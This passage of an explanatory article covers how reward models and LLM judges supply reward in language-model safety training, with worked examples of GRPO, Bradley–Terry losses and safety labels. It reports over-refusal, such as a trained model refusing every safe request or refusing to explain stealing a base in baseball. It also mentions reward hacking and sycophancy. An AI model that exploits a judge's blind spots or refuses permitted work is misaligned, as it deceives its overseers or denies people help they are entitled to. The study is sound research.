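# Reward models and rubric-guided LLM judges as sources of reward in safety training

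## How reward steers safety training

In safety training, developers shape how a language model responds to requests that could lead to harm. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text and absorbs most of its knowledge, including knowledge that could hurt people. Developers shape the responses partly by giving the model good examples to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

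In mathematics or programming, a short script can supply the reward by comparing an answer with the known result or running code against tests. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these fixed checks are harder to exploit than a learned scorer but only work where a clear answer exists. Nobody can write a script that decides whether a reply to someone in distress was kind enough, or whether an explanation of a toxin gave too much detail.

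Developers use language models to produce the reward in two main ways. A reward model is a language model with a scoring output, which developers train on examples of better and worse responses until it can predict how good a new one is. A judge is a separate language model that receives written criteria, called a rubric, in its prompt and scores the response against them, usually without being trained for the task. Some developers use the two together.

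### The written rules behind the number

A safety reward is a proxy for rules that people wrote, which consist of a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy is a taxonomy of unsafe content. For instance, it might disallow instructions for committing a violent crime but allow a news summary of the same crime. The behaviour policy specifies how the model should respond to each kind of request. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives a short behaviour policy with three types of response. If a user asks for criminal hate speech, the model should give a "hard refusal", which briefly apologises and says it cannot help, without lecturing. If a user admits to self-harm or asks for advice on it, the model should give a "soft refusal", which also declines but includes an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should comply with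 benign requests.

Two companies with the same content policy could still train quite different models, because one wants a flat refusal where the other wants a careful partial answer. The models would differ most on borderline requests, which are close to the line between allowed and disallowed. Some of these are safe requests that look unsafe, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. Others have both legitimate and harmful uses. If a model refuses a request it should answer under the policy, such as the Python question, that is an over-refusal.

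OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a change in the company's behaviour policy. Developers had traditionally trained models either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the policy allowed the prompt. This worked against openly malicious prompts but worked badly when the user's intent was unclear, especially in fields like biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be harmless but a detailed one can give an attacker real help. OpenAI's new approach, called safe-completions, is based on the safety of the model's response rather than on sorting users into good and bad. A reward for the older approach mostly had to detect refusals, whereas a reward for safe-completions has to measure how much dangerous detail a response contains and how useful the rest is, which is harder.

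### One request through the loop

Suppose a user says they run security training at a company and asks how phishing emails get past spam filters. The answer has obvious honest and dishonest uses.

A model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning before it is trained with rewards. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses word by word, using the same prediction objective as in pretraining. This teaches the model the general manner of an assistant and the basic form of a refusal. Because the model learns only from responses that somebody wrote or selected, this training does not correct mistakes the model makes in its own words.

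Supervised fine-tuning may account for most of the safety properties of some models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied Gemini's fine-tuning mixture to a model that had only been pretrained. The team concluded that most safety-relevant properties in Gemini come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which warns against extending it to other model families or assuming it will hold for future Geminis. It is still a reason to be cautious about crediting a finished model's good behaviour to its reward.

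Reinforcement learning then starts from the fine-tuned model. For the phishing question, the trained model samples several responses, called rollouts. Say there are four:

- A is a ready-to-send phishing email with steps for evading filters.
- B explains the general tricks and how staff can spot them.
- C is a short, polite refusal.
- D is a refusal with a lecture about cybercrime.

A reward source scores all four responses. An update then changes the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with other requests, typically many thousands of times.

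In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses in advance, developers train a reward model to predict the human choices, and the reward model scores the rollouts. People could never score rollouts fast enough to do this themselves. The update doesn't depend on how the score was produced, so a developer can replace the reward model with an LLM judge, or add the two scores together, without changing the rest of the training process.

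Two update methods come up throughout this literature. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. "Policy" here means the model being trained, not a set of written rules. PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict how much reward the trained model can expect. A response's advantage is roughly its actual reward minus this prediction, and the update makes responses that did better than predicted more likely. PPO also limits the size of each step. Once the probability of a word has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

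Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the limit on step size and drops the value model. It samples a group of G responses to the same request and uses their average as the yardstick. The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

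In a made-up example, the phishing kit gets a reward of 0, the explanation 1, the short refusal 0.4 and the lecture 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The explanation gets an advantage of +1.60, the phishing kit −1.07 and the lecture −0.53. The short refusal's reward equals the mean, so its advantage is zero.

The formula has two side effects that matter when designing a safety reward. First, if all four responses receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. This happens easily when the judge gives only pass or fail and the model refuses every time. Second, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. If three responses score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Random variation of 0.02 in a judge's scores can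 therefore affect the model as much as a real difference in safety.

Both methods usually come with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With PPO, developers commonly subtract it from the reward:

total reward = r − β · log( p(response) / p₀(response) )

Here p is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.05 the response loses about 0.12 points. Averaged over many rollouts, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, so many papers call this a "KL penalty". GRPO as first published put the same kind of term directly into the training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward.

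The penalty keeps the model's language from degenerating and keeps rollouts close to the kind of text that the reward source scored sensibly. On very different text, a response can get a high score because of a scoring error. Reward hacking means raising the reward through such errors without behaving any better. A larger β strengthens the penalty and makes reward hacking less likely, but it also slows the improvements that the developer wants, so choosing β always involves a compromise.

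### Why safety needs its own signal

The phishing example also shows what happens when the reward comes from the wrong source. The table lists an invented score for each response from each of three sources, followed by the resulting GRPO advantage.

| Response | Helpfulness score alone | Crude safety filter | Score that follows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: phishing kit | 0.9 (+1.26) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.07) |
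| B: explanation with advice for staff | 0.7 (+0.70) | 0 (−1.00) | 1.0 (+1.60) |
| C: short refusal | 0.1 (−0.98) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.4 (0) |
| D: refusal with lecture | 0.1 (−0.98) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.2 (−0.53) |

A model might answer a request about phishing with a phishing kit, a good explanation of phishing techniques, a polite refusal or a lecture. A reward based only on helpfulness scores the kit highest because it is the most complete answer. A crude filter that fails any response discussing phishing techniques gives the explanation the same penalty as the kit, and the lecture the same reward as the polite refusal. A model trained on that filter's signal for long enough will learn to refuse anything related to phishing.

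OpenAI found the same trade-off between usefulness and safety in trained models. It plotted usefulness, the share of safe prompts a model correctly answers, against safety, the share of unsafe prompts it correctly refuses. Models trained without a safety reward tended to be more useful and less safe, while models trained on helpfulness data plus human-labelled safety data tended to be very safe and less useful. Careful human labelling did not prevent excess caution, which suggests that over-refusal is not only a defect of simple filters. OpenAI notes that a model that refuses everything would have zero utility, though it would score perfectly on safety. Measuring only one of the two is therefore of little use in evaluating a safety reward.

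Asking people which response is better overall yields a single score but no record of their reasons. A rater who picks the explanation over the phishing kit might have found it safer or just clearer. Wolfe makes this complaint about preference data generally, because one label combines several dimensions of quality and the developer loses control over each of them. A separate preference dataset for every dimension would restore that control, but it would require more data and leave the developer with more reward models to maintain.

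### Where reward models and judges came from

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues at Anthropic took the first step towards separate signals by collecting separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In some conversations, crowd workers asked a model for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response. The team trained reward models on the two datasets together and found that the two goals were in tension, because an evasive answer is nearly always harmless but rarely helpful.

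Later that year, Glaese, McAleese, Trębacz and colleagues presented DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained with a reward based partly on written rules. The team wrote 23 rules, including ones against making threats and pretending to be human. Each rule needed its own human labels, which raters produced by trying to trick the agent into breaking that rule and then labelling whether it had. The researchers used these labels to train a model that estimates the probability that a response violates a given rule, and they used it in reinforcement learning alongside an ordinary preference reward model. Sparrow still broke its rules in about 8 percent of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

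Constitutional AI, published by Anthropic in December 2022, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues gave the model two responses and a principle from a short written list, the "constitution", and asked which response fitted the principle better. They then trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

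OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes "rule-based reward models", which were judges despite their name. GPT-4 itself read a response and a multiple-choice rubric, then sorted the response into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, a rambling refusal or disallowed content. The class determined part of the reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI later developed this into rule-based rewards, in which a fixed language model grades each rollout against short written statements. PPO receives the result together with the score of a helpful-only reward model, which is trained on comparisons that ignore safety. OpenAI has used the approach since the launch of GPT-4.

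Constitutional AI and GPT-4's training both used a language model as a judge to apply written rules, but at different stages. In Constitutional AI, the judge labelled comparisons before reinforcement learning began, and those labels influenced the trained model only through a reward model. GPT-4's judge scored the rollouts directly during reinforcement learning.

A judge that labels training data runs once per comparison, and a reward model that takes less compute then does the scoring. But when the safety policy changes, the developer has to relabel the data and retrain the reward model, which also adds its own errors to those it inherits from the labels. If the judge scores rollouts directly, an edited rubric takes effect in the next run. This requires far more judge calls, since scoring eight responses to each of 500 requests takes 4,000 calls for a single training step. The trained model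 is also optimized directly against the judge, so it can learn to exploit any blind spot the judge has. Wolfe sees the main advantage for safety as not having to collect new data every time the criteria change, but adds that this holds only in domains where the judge is known to perform well.

### What developers disclose about their rewards

Developers publish most major models with a system card or model card, a document that describes the model and the tests it went through. The cards cover test results at length but tend to include only a sentence or two on the source of the safety reward.

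xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes using a language model to score rollouts directly for the severity of an undesirable behaviour, then lowering the reward of those that show it. xAI applies the penalty in environments built to provoke the behaviour, or across several environments regardless of the task. The description appears in the card's section on loss of control, which covers behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

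The card does not show how much effect the penalty had. On MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe when pressed to lie, the dishonesty rate fell from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.27 for the single-agent version of Grok 4.20, but xAI suggests improved instruction-following as a possible cause. One of the card's two sycophancy measures fell only from 0.36 to 0.35. The card gives neither the judge's rubric nor the size of the penalty.

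xAI discloses less about refusal training. It fine-tunes the model on responses that reason about the refusal policy, then runs reinforcement learning on benign and harmful queries "to improve the refusal boundary". xAI does not state in the model card what scores the responses during reinforcement learning. It uses a separate model to grade refusals when it tests the finished system, but that does not show what supplies the reward in training.

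OpenAI's account of rule-based rewards is much fuller than anything xAI offers, but it covers OpenAI's practice only up to GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports that it scored responses to production-like conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed test set, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI does not say there whether a reward model or a judge assigned the scores.

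OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits better alignment to changes ranging from the company's pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Its section on data and training explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers and helps it follow safety policies, but does not say what does the grading.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the successor to the short list of 2022. It also mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is how one would collect data for a reward model, but the card's introductory account of training mentions neither a reward model nor a judge.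 In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next release's card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between that card's training summary and earlier ones.

Google's public descriptions are similarly general. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the company's means of aligning models with its content safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preferences among that model's post-training data. Such data could be used to train a reward model for either safety or helpfulness, and the card's description of the dataset does not connect it to either.

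## Training a safety reward model on ranked responses

To build a safety reward model from preferences, a developer chooses prompts, samples several responses to each, has people or a language model rank them, splits each ranking into pairs, and trains a model to score the higher-ranked response in each pair above the other. The training step varies little between projects. Most problems arise from the data, and because a ranking shows which response is safest but not whether any of them is safe.

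### From prompts to pairs

The prompts need to include both requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a conventional human-labelled dataset that OpenAI built as a baseline for its rule-based rewards. OpenAI used a moderation model, which detects unsafe text, to help select about 6,700 conversations. Some end with an unsafe request, and others with a borderline request that the policy allows, such as classifying hateful text.

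A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as the model learns to handle them safely. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started with prompts from public safety datasets. Their model came to handle most of these safely during training, so from the second round researchers attacked it by hand to find prompts that still led to harmful responses. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from the same group at Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had language models write most of the 44,600 prompts and asked for versions ranging from minor to severe harm.

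The responses to each prompt need to differ. If a model refuses the same request four times, the reward model can learn only about styles of refusal from the ranking. OpenAI let its annotators sample from a helpful-only model, which would produce disallowed content on request, and told them to resample until the four responses received a range of scores. Ji and colleagues generated one response at the default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, then kept the responses that were clear and different from each other.

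OpenAI's annotators rated each of the four responses from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues give a simplified version of a rating instruction for requests that call for a hard refusal. A short apology with a statement of inability gets 7, a refusal loses a point for each undesirable quality, and a response with disallowed content gets 1. The table shows one invented set of responses rated by this instruction and another for a safe request that looks unsafe.

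| Rank | Request for code that infects visitors to a website | Question about how to steal a base in baseball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | A full answer about timing, leads and reading the pitcher |
| 2 | A refusal that calls the request reprehensible | The same answer after a warning that stealing is wrong |
| 3 | A refusal that calls the request reprehensible and then changes the subject to pizza | A vague reply that suggests asking a coach |
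| 4 | Working malicious code | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |

The same refusal ranks first in one set and last in the other. A reward model that learns only that refusals are good, or only that they are bad, will rank one of the two sets incorrectly, so the model has to learn which requests call for a refusal.

Four strictly ranked responses give six pairs: 1 over 2, 1 over 3, 1 over 4, 2 over 3, 2 over 4 and 3 over 4. For the malicious code request, three of these pairs train the reward model to score any refusal above the code, and the other three compare one refusal with another. If the annotator considers the two flawed refusals equally bad, the tie removes their pair and leaves five.

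K ranked responses give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs and the model in effect trained on it several times. OpenAI then kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, since the reward model scores each response once and every pair reuses the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out that averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked responses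 would have six times the weight of a prompt with four.

Annotators can give one overall ranking or answer separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety when asked separately, compared with 61.7 percent for a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but fewer than 80 percent of the single ones. Separate questions help, but annotators still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons, so the reward model learns from many labels that another annotator would have reversed.

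Ji and colleagues collected both single and separate preferences for the same responses and trained models on each. A model based on Llama 2 and trained on separate preferences beat its starting model on harmlessness 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for the version trained on single preferences. For an older model based on the first Llama, the figures were 86.5 and 86.1 percent. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

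### The Bradley–Terry loss

In a reward model, the scoring output usually replaces the layer that predicts the next word. The standard loss for training a reward model comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that people's choices between two responses depend only on the difference in their scores:

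P(better response preferred) = σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Suppose the reward model scores the clean refusal 1 point above the malicious code. The gap is then 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If it scores the refusal 1 point below the code, the gap is −1, σ(−1) is 0.269, and the loss is 1.313. With equal scores, the loss is 0.693. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.73 for the reversed one, so training adjusts the scores more when the model ranks a pair incorrectly.

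Suppose the reward model scores the four responses to the malicious code request 2, 1, 0 and −1, from best to worst. Three of the six pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2, and one has a gap of 3. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.207, and further training would lower it by spreading the scores out.

### Order without a zero point

Adding 10 to all four scores leaves every gap the same, so the average loss is still 0.207. The loss does not penalise the malicious code's new score of 9, and it would also allow a score of 2 for the ideal answer about stealing a base. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that the likelihood depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Each prompt can therefore have its own offset, so a reward model can rank two unsafe responses correctly and still give both a high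 score.

OpenAI dealt with part of this problem for InstructGPT. Before reinforcement learning, it shifted the reward model's scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. But this shift was the same for every prompt, so it could not correct offsets that differ between prompts. In practice, the offsets are probably not completely arbitrary, because one network scores all the prompts and tends to give similar text similar scores.

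The missing zero point matters little if a developer uses the score only in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any offset that the responses share. PPO's value model can learn to account for much of such an offset. The missing zero point causes problems when a developer compares the score with a fixed threshold, for instance to filter out unsafe responses. Meta, with its Llama 2 models, and Dai and colleagues both combined safety and helpfulness scores in ways that depend on such a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to convert the raw scores into probabilities for uses like safety gating.

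A ranking also gives little information about how much worse one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other. Nearly everyone would prefer a clean refusal to one that digresses about pizza, and nearly everyone would also prefer it to malicious code, so the two pairs call for about the same gap even though only the malicious code is dangerous. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) raises this objection and adds that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate how often people would make the same choice. In the paper's experiments, the Bradley–Terry model was poor at predicting the values that labellers gave directly.

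For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta made the reward model's loss depend on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. Annotators marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and Meta subtracted a matching margin from the gap between the two responses' scores. In the version with large margins, the margin was 3 for a significantly better response and 0 for a negligibly better one. With a margin of 3, the loss for a gap of 1 is 2.127 instead of 0.313, so training pushes the two scores much further apart. Meta tested the change on its helpfulness reward model, where average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5 to 62.9 percent.

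### Adding safe and unsafe labels

Annotators can supply the zero point that rankings lack with little extra work. They have already read the responses to rank them for safety, so they can also mark each one as safe or unsafe.

Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on ranked pairs of responses. Annotators wrote a prompt, often an adversarial one, and chose between two responses. They also recorded whether both responses were safe (47 percent of the safety data), both were unsafe (35 percent), or only the preferred one was safe (18 percent). Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. For pairs in which both responses were unsafe, the ranking loss alone would have trained the reward model to raise the score of an unsafe response.

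Meta added an auxiliary loss that trained the reward model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. It then compared the reward models trained with and without this loss on its safety test set.

| Measure | Ranking loss only | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses that scored below zero | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| Correct order when only the preferred response was safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
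| Correct order when both responses were safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct order when both responses were unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Correct order over all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |

The auxiliary loss barely changed how the model ranked responses, but it made zero a much better threshold for catching unsafe ones. The comparison does not include the share of safe responses that also scored below zero. Some of the gain could therefore come from lower scores overall, since a model that scored every response below zero would catch all the unsafe ones.

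The table also shows that the reward model was weak at comparing two responses that were both safe or both unsafe. It nearly always preferred a safe response to an unsafe one, but when both were safe it agreed with the annotator only 57 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Part of this is noise in the labels, because annotators disagree more when responses are similar. The weakness still matters because once a trained model has mostly stopped producing unsafe responses, the reward model is mostly comparing safe ones, which is where it is least accurate. Meta found that making helpfulness data 10 percent of the reward model's training mix was especially useful for pairs of safe responses.

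Dai and colleagues wrote the safe or unsafe label directly into the loss. They call their safety model a cost model, because a higher score C means more harm. In each pair, w is the more harmful response and l the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one:

loss = −log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to harm instead of quality. The other two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below zero.

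If two harmful responses have costs of 2 and 1, in the right order, the ranking term is 0.313 and the sign terms are 0.127 and 0.313, for a total loss of 0.753. Lowering both costs by 3, to −1 and −2, makes both responses look harmless. The ranking term stays at 0.313 because the gap is unchanged, so the ranking loss alone could not distinguish the two cases. The sign terms rise to 1.313 and 2.127, which brings the total to 3.753.

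Dai and colleagues explain the sign terms as comparisons with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero. Harmful responses should have a higher cost than this one, and harmless responses a lower cost. The cost model therefore still follows the Bradley-Terry model, but all prompts now share one fixed reference point. To produce the safety labels, annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

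Over three rounds of training, the cost model ordered between 74 and 76 percent of test pairs correctly. It gave 95.6 percent of responses a score with the correct sign in the first round, but only 84.5 and 85.9 percent in the next two. The drop probably reflects harder data, since the prompts included hand-made attacks from the second round on. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method went from 53.1 to 2.5 percent harmful responses on the evaluation set. That drop reflects the whole method, including the way it balances helpfulness against the cost score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on the same pair of models, points out that the original method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its safety constraint.

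DeepSeek did not use rankings to train the safety reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model. It collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled the responses safe or unsafe according to written guidelines, and trained the reward model pointwise, meaning on one response at a time. A typical loss for this is −log σ(s · r), where s is now +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. This is the sign term from the cost model's loss, without the ranking term. DeepSeek kept pairwise training for helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs that another of its models had judged.

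Pointwise training needs only one response per prompt and produces a zero point automatically, but it discards all information about order within each class. A clean refusal and a judgemental one have the same target, and so do a full answer about stealing a base and a needless refusal, unless the guidelines count the refusal as unsafe. When every response in a GRPO group is safe, the differences in score are mostly noise, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. A helpfulness score could distinguish between these responses, but DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the safety set or the helpfulness set and used only the matching reward model.

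Dai and colleagues came closest to testing this choice. When they replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, which had not been trained on the rankings, training reduced harm much less effectively. The result supports collecting both rankings and labels, but it comes from one small model in 2023, and DeepSeek's reward model was far larger.

DeepSeek's safety reward model scores both the reasoning and the final answer, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning even when the answer is harmless. Its helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

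### Degrees of harm

A safe or unsafe label treats a mild insult and instructions for a mass poisoning alike. Ji and colleagues added three levels of severity to PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and covers 19 categories of harm:

- Minor harm has small, short-term effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law. It can hurt individuals badly or affect groups in a limited way, and it calls for professional or government intervention.
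- Severe harm often targets groups and has widespread, lasting effects that take national or international resources to deal with.

Of the unsafe pairs, 13.5 percent are minor, 72.5 percent moderate and 14 percent severe. People and a language model annotated the data together, which gave more consistent labels than the group's earlier human-only process.

The team trained a moderation classifier on the severity levels. Its overall accuracy was 85 percent, but it recognised only 47 percent of minor cases and 64 percent of severe ones, compared with 85 percent of moderate ones. If a reward depended on this classifier, more than a third of severe responses would get the wrong penalty, although some would still get the penalty for moderate harm.

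Their cost model did not use the severity levels. It learned from rankings and the same safe or unsafe labels as in the group's earlier work. Its scores still rose and fell with human annotators' safety grades, and its zero point was between grades 3 and 4, where the annotators drew the line between unsafe and safe. This suggests that a cost model can learn some information about severity without severity labels. To strengthen this effect, a developer could give pairs with a large difference in severity a larger margin, as Meta did with strength of preference.

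The responses in PKU-SafeRLHF come from fairly small Llama-based models, and almost all the data is in English. A reward model trained on them may not recognise the subtler failures of a much stronger model. Similarly, Meta's reward models lost accuracy whenever Llama 2's responses changed during training, so Meta gathered new comparisons every week using the latest versions of the model.

### The missing refusals

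The first model trained with OpenAI's human-labelled baseline got a perfect score for safety but refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The baseline had a flaw, which the team discovered only after reinforcement learning had finished.

Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the ranked sets for safe requests. The instructions asked annotators to collect diverse responses but did not specify how many of these sets should include a refusal, and only a third of the sets contained a badly rated refusal. The training data had equal numbers of prompts calling for a hard refusal and for an answer, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

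This kind of gap is dangerous with the Bradley–Terry loss because, in a set without a refusal, every pair compares one answer with another, and the loss provides no information about how a refusal should score. The reward model then scores refusals based on what it learned from other prompts, where refusals usually won. When the team checked the scores on safe requests, refusals got almost as much reward as helpful answers. Refusals are also easy to write and never receive the penalty for disallowed content, so reinforcement learning is likely to favor them.

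The flawed data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data. The other 99 percent was helpfulness comparisons, which did not prevent the failure.

OpenAI repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the less-than-ideal responses in every set for a safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50 that it had written. The model trained with a new reward model, built from the repaired data, no longer refused everything, but it was still cautious. In a human evaluation it answered 84.7 percent of the safe requests, against 98.1 percent for a model trained only for helpfulness, and in one sample response it flatly refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The list may be part of the reason, since about 50 stock refusals cover only some of the ways a model can decline.

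A developer could have found the problem before training by checking, for each type of request, how many ranked sets contain a refusal and where it ranks.

Annotators also make errors that a count doesn't reveal. When OpenAI's annotators ranked responses to users who talked about self-harm, some favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. OpenAI's policy for these conversations was to encourage the user to seek help without listing specific resources, but annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions, in this case about where the user lives.

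This mistake is harder to repair than the missing refusals because it can't be fixed by swapping one stock response for another. Someone has to find the affected comparisons and relabel them. The finished reward model contains no rule about hotlines that a developer could edit, although some newer reward models take the policy text as input.

### Auditing a language model's labels

A language model can do the ranking instead of people, as in Constitutional AI. This saves money and time, but the model can misread a request, as human annotators can, and its ranking usually doesn't show how it interpreted the request. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) set up a labelling process that records this interpretation.

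Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fills in a short form for each response instead of giving a verdict directly. The form covers the prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and the response, such as whether it refuses and whether it gives useful information. Eight written rules then turn the entries into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict wins the comparison. Anyone who doubts a label can trace it back to the entry that produced it.

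In the first version of the process, the model filled in the whole form with both the prompt and one response in its context. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same prompt differently for the two responses. For example, it might classify a question as a request for instructions when the response contained instructions, but as merely informational when the response was a refusal.

Lyu and Rahmani then had the model read each prompt once, on its own, and used that reading for all the responses. Of the 465 pairs that still had a clear winner, 65 reversed, or about one in seven. Two other language models reading the same prompts reversed 46 and 40 of the resulting labels. These reversals show how much the labels depend on the reading of the prompt. They are not error rates, because nobody established which labels were right.

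Lyu and Rahmani also tried the ordinary method of having the Llama model judge each response directly, with the same rules described in its prompt, and the results differed again. The judge rated one response above the other in 443 pairs, and it disagreed with the rule-based label on 93 of them.

The team also compared the model's labels for 200 prompts with the votes of six human raters. The model completed the form for 192 of them. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts that asked for something harmful related to self-harm. It answered these eight with a refusal or a message of support, as if the user were talking to it. A developer who discarded failed labels would lose more than a third of the examples in one of the most sensitive categories, and might not notice because the overall success rate was 96 percent.

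When the model did fill in the form, it marked 43 prompts as asking for explicit steps although the raters had mostly decided otherwise, and it never made the opposite mistake. Under the rules, a request for steps on a sensitive topic makes a refusal justified and an informative answer harmful, so these errors push labels towards refusal.

To see whether the labels affected behaviour, Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it on the 443 pairs with each set of labels, using five random seeds per set. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Before training, the model refused 45.2 percent of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 45.6 percent after training with the judge's labels and 40.5 percent after training with the labels based on a single reading of each prompt. Reversing about a fifth of the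 labels thus lowered over-refusal by 5 percentage points. Refusals of toxic prompts stayed close to 85 percent with both sets, with no detectable difference between them.

The comparison somewhat favours the rule-based labels, because the pairs were selected using the rule-based process. The refusal rates come from a program that looks for typical phrases in the first 400 characters, so they do not show whether the additional answers were any good. The experiment also involved no reward model, so it does not show how much of the difference would remain if a developer trained one on the labels and used it to score rollouts.

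## Turning a written policy into a judge's score

To score a rollout against a policy, a judge needs the policy in a form it can apply. Human annotators similarly need instructions specific enough that different people reach the same verdict. The main choice is how much of the policy the judge handles at once. OpenAI has used both graders that answer one narrow question at a time and reasoning models that read a whole specification. Researchers at Microsoft had a judge compare rollouts with each other instead of scoring each one separately.

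### Yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues built rule-based rewards from narrow questions because they had observed that language models answer these more accurately. A model is better at telling whether a text contains an apology than at rating a response under a long, layered policy. They turned each question into a proposition, a statement about the response that is either true or false. They wrote 21 propositions, and the table shows how seven of them count for each type of response in the behaviour policy.

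| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Judges the user or the request | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | No rule |
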